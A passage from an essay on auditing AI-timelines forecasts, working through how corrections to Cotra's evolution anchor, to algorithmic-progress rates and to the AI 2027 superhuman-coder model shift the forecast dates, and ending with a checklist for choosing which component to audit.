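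In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil uses Hanson's model, in which life that expands through space arises on about one planet in 10^20. Raising that chance to roughly even odds would take 10^(20/N) times as much time, where N is the number of hard steps in evolution. The computation grows by the same factor, which is 100 for ten hard steps and 10^10 for two. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a plausible range of three to 12 steps and put the adjustment at zero to six orders of magnitude.

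The missing cost could be zero because AI researchers don't have to repeat every step of evolution. In Hanson's model, the hard steps that succeed tend to be spread evenly through a planet's history, hundreds of millions of years apart. Apes became humans within a few million years, which is too fast for a hard step. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared in that period, the Earth's luck came earlier, perhaps at the origin of life, and a rerun that starts from animals with neurons wouldn't need to repeat that luck. Octopuses and birds also evolved considerable intelligence independently, which suggests that the later stages weren't a fluke. Erdil found the argument plausible but remained unsure that it removed the problem.

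## Working out how far a correction moves the forecast

Cotra's forecast is a weighted average. Each anchor gives its own probability that TAI arrives by a certain year, and she multiplies that probability by the anchor's weight and adds up the results. Correcting one anchor therefore has this effect:

Change in the forecast = weight × change in that anchor's own probability by the given year

The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, so correcting it can lower the chance of TAI by 2100 by at most ten points, from 78% to 68%. The drop would be that large only if the anchor alone implied that TAI was certain by 2100. Karnofsky put the chance under the anchor alone at roughly 50%, so moving its whole weight to "not this century" would lower the forecast by about five points, to about 73%.

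The correction moves the median very little. Suppose, for illustration, that the evolution anchor alone gives a 10% chance of TAI by 2050. It then contributes one of the 47 percentage points in Cotra's forecast for 2050. The forecast rises by about 1.5 points a year around then, so losing that point delays the median by less than a year.

The forecast also depends on where the anchor's weight goes. Someone who decided that the evolution anchor was worthless might delete it and share its 10% among the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights. That would raise the chance of TAI by 2100 to about 81%, because the evolution anchor gives a lower chance than the average of the others. Sempere's objection implies a lower chance instead, since it makes the anchor's computation larger and its date later.

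The formula works only because Cotra averages the anchors. One reviewer of her draft wanted to multiply the distributions together, as statisticians do with several uncertain measurements of one quantity. Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first TAI will look like, and at most one can be right. A weighted average is the correct method for such hypotheses.

### Sempere's suggested updates

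Sempere thought readers should widen their timelines slightly towards later dates. He also thought they should be slightly less confident in Karnofsky's "most important century" essays, which rely on advanced AI arriving this century, and slightly more favourable to projects that save money for future philanthropy. He put each of these updates at 0.1% to 10%.

The low end was for people who track their timelines in a spreadsheet and don't much care about the evolution anchor, but want to record evidence against their view. The high end was for people who shift all of the anchor's weight to much longer timelines and strongly prefer Cotra's forecast to those of her colleagues Carlsmith and Tom Davidson. This agrees with the formula if 10% means the share of the probability that moves to later dates. The chance of TAI by 2100 falls by only half as much, because half of that share was already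 on dates after 2100.

Sempere also suggested an update about the research community, but didn't put a number on it. He said that perhaps people find arguments for short timelines more often than arguments for long ones, and that perhaps nobody had examined Open Philanthropy's reports very closely. He added that anyone who relied mainly on the evolution anchor should update by much more than 10%.

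### When the anchor serves as a bound

Karnofsky relied on the evolution anchor more than Cotra's weights would suggest. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the report. He doubted that anyone would build TAI through one enormous training run, and he accepted that suitable training data and environments might be very hard to create. He still thought the report showed which dates would be surprising.

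He gave TAI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The first two figures don't depend on the evolution anchor. For 2060 he relied on very large neural network training runs becoming affordable and on 40 years of further research. For 2100 he added that people could by then afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed, "to re-create the progress that was made by natural selection". Sempere's objection applies directly to that claim.

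The objection does not affect Karnofsky's other reason for his 2100 estimate, which is 80 years of research. He also said he could sympathise with estimates for 2100 as low as one in three, so a reader could discount the evolution argument heavily and still be within the range he finds reasonable.

A sceptic who distrusts comparisons between brains and neural networks may find the evolution anchor the only persuasive part of the report, since it is based on something that really happened. The table compares Cotra's 10% weight on the evolution anchor with a sceptic's 80%. This illustration assumes that the uncertainty about the anchor follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, and that the computation affordable in 2100 equals the anchor's original median.

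| Environment cost compared with the neurons | Anchor's own chance of TAI by 2100 | Fall in forecast, 10% weight | Fall in forecast, 80% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – | – |
| Equal | 48% | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| 10 times as much | 42% | 0.8 points | 7 points |
| 10 million times as much | 8% | 4 points | 34 points |
| 10 billion times as much | 2% | 5 points | 38 points |

With Cotra's weight on the evolution anchor, even the environment compute that Yagudin called a disaster lowers the forecast by only five percentage points. The sceptic's forecast falls by more than that if simulating the environment takes ten times as much compute as simulating the neurons, and Yagudin's disaster case removes nearly all of the sceptic's reason to expect TAI this century.

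The delay can also be very long, because Cotra's trends level off. Once prices, algorithms and spending have all reached their limits, affordable computation grows only as fast as GDP. If GDP grew by 3% a year, another tenfold increase would take 78 years.

### Whether it is wrong and whether it matters

The commenter who had divided the Earth into squares argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that simulating the environment would probably take a feasible amount of computation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this depended on how quickly simulations become more efficient. Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress on studies of machine learning, and software that simulates a world might improve more slowly.

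The commenter thought the correction could move the forecast in either direction. They added that Cotra's spreadsheet lets users set a separate rate of progress for each anchor, and that nobody would ever need as much computation as the evolution anchor assumes anyway.

Shah objected to both additions. He argued that if someone published a model in which AI arrives N years from now and set N to 1,000, a critic who argued for 10 would have found a flaw, even though anyone can change N in the spreadsheet. He also complained that the commenter had first defended the estimate and then, when the defence ran into trouble, switched to saying that it didn't matter.

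Shah thinks that when someone criticizes one step in a long argument, you should either say that the real disagreement is about something else or examine that step while temporarily accepting the critic's other assumptions. You can do both if you keep the two replies separate. Shah put very little weight on the evolution anchor, so he and the commenter agreed about the forecast all along.

This is a reason for anyone auditing a forecast to settle whether a component is wrong before arguing that it doesn't matter, since an error is there for every reader but its importance depends on how each reader uses the component. The commenter went on to concede this, saying they had thought of the evolution anchor only as a loose upper limit and hadn't realised that some people treated it as a serious argument for advanced AI by 2100. For those people, the commenter said, a few extra orders of magnitude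 could delay the date by decades or even centuries, and the calculation with squares might not be good enough.

### The component that did go wrong

Cotra's forecast was most wrong about how fast effective compute would grow. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that it grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with 3.6 in the forecast. His figures come from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions in a later model by Davidson.

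10.7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3 times more growth each year than forecast

Over ten years: 3^10 ≈ 59,000, or nearly five orders of magnitude

This error in the growth rate affects the whole forecast because the rate determines when every anchor becomes affordable. If simulating the environment takes ten times as much compute as simulating the neurons, the compute requirement rises by about one order of magnitude, but only for the evolution anchor, which has a tenth of the total weight.

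Faster algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the forecast had assumed an annual gain of 30%. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the same rate, with models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs.

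Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and found that the amount had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Even the unadjusted 16 months would have been too slow, since a threefold gain each year means halving every seven or eight months.

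Cotra had warned readers that, of her model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She said much the same about the evolution anchor among her hypotheses, but of the two, only algorithmic progress affected the whole forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the thin evidence on algorithms but mentioned it only briefly, in a critique that was mainly about hardware prices. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research later predicted faster algorithmic progress, and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of distributions.

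Alexander found that keeping only the central anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. This supports the view that the evolution anchor has little effect on the median. The required computation still matters, though, because errors would not cancel if every anchor were wrong in the same direction.

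*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says that Davidson's model takes its training requirement from the same method as Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, which now gives a date of about 2030. He used Epoch AI's growth figures, and he cut the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, based on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Alexander attributes the new date to the growth figures.

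| Change | What it affects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move the evolution anchor's weight to "not this century" | One anchor with 10% of the weight | Cotra's median moves later by less than a year (illustrative) |
| Add AI speeding up AI research | Every anchor | Median moves from 2053 to 2043 |
| Use Epoch AI's growth rates | All of Davidson's model | 2040 becomes late 2034 |
| Cut the training requirement to 2e32 FLOP | All of Davidson's model | 2040 becomes 2032 |
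| Make both of Crox's changes | All of Davidson's model | 2040 becomes late 2028 |

Crox's dates are for AI that can automate the whole economy, so they aren't strictly comparable with Cotra's. He also entered the new growth rates cautiously, and he called the lower computation requirement the more debatable change. Still, lowering the requirement moved the date more than the new growth rates did, so the amount of computation required matters a great deal when a correction applies to all of it.

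Cotra shortened her timelines before most of this evidence existed. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now set a lower bar for TAI. She thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research, which would then speed up everything else. None of her reasons concerned the evolution anchor.

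Sempere's correction can usefully be compared with one of Cotra's own. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she explains that she had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Yagudin would have called an error of about that size in the evolution anchor a mistake, but this one affected every anchor. At the growth rate in the original forecast, correcting it brings all the dates forward by nearly two years.

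All these calculations assume that Cotra would have left the other inputs alone. A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suspected that social pressure had largely determined the forecast, and that she would have adjusted another input to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander thought this unlikely because Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, which left her little choice. But inputs do influence one another, as Cotra's reasons for leaving the evolution anchor at 1e41 show.

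### A similar audit of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An accompanying model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends a trend in the time horizon of AI systems, measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates them. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

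In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The main target was a curve that grows faster than exponentially. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes, which takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

4.5 months ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The curve reaches an infinite horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure had a large effect on the result, but the model included no uncertainty range for it.

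The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve. It argues that the trend must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. The team decided it should have given such curves a higher probability than its original 45%.

The team did accept a different correction, to a bug the critique had exposed in how the code calculated the speedup from AI helping with research. Fixing it made the median nine months later. Together with further corrections from the critics titotal and Peter Johnson and from the team itself, this moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

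That is a fall of 25 points, five times as much as Cotra's forecast would fall if the evolution anchor's weight moved to "not this century". The corrected parts affected every run of this version of the model, so their effect was not limited by a small weight. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and went on to build a new model. In a later quarterly update, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them.

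### Choosing which component to audit

1. **Start with the use.** Decide which output people rely on, such as the median, the chance within ten years or the upper bound. The evolution anchor hardly affects the first two.
2. **Find how much of the result each component affects.** An anchor affects its own weight's worth of the forecast. A growth rate or a starting price affects everything.
3. **Try extreme but defensible values.** The studies Cotra cited allowed halving times for algorithms from 13 to 36 months. Over 30 years, ignoring her limits on progress, those two values differ by more than five orders of magnitude on every anchor.
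4. **Try an absurd value too.** If the answer hardly changes when a starting point falls from minutes to nanoseconds, some other assumption is producing the result.
5. **Check the evidence.** Look for inputs that depend on a single study, have no range of uncertainty, or come with the forecaster's own warning about lack of time.
6. **Audit the component with the largest effect and the weakest evidence first.** Establish whether it is wrong, then calculate the change separately for each way people use the forecast.
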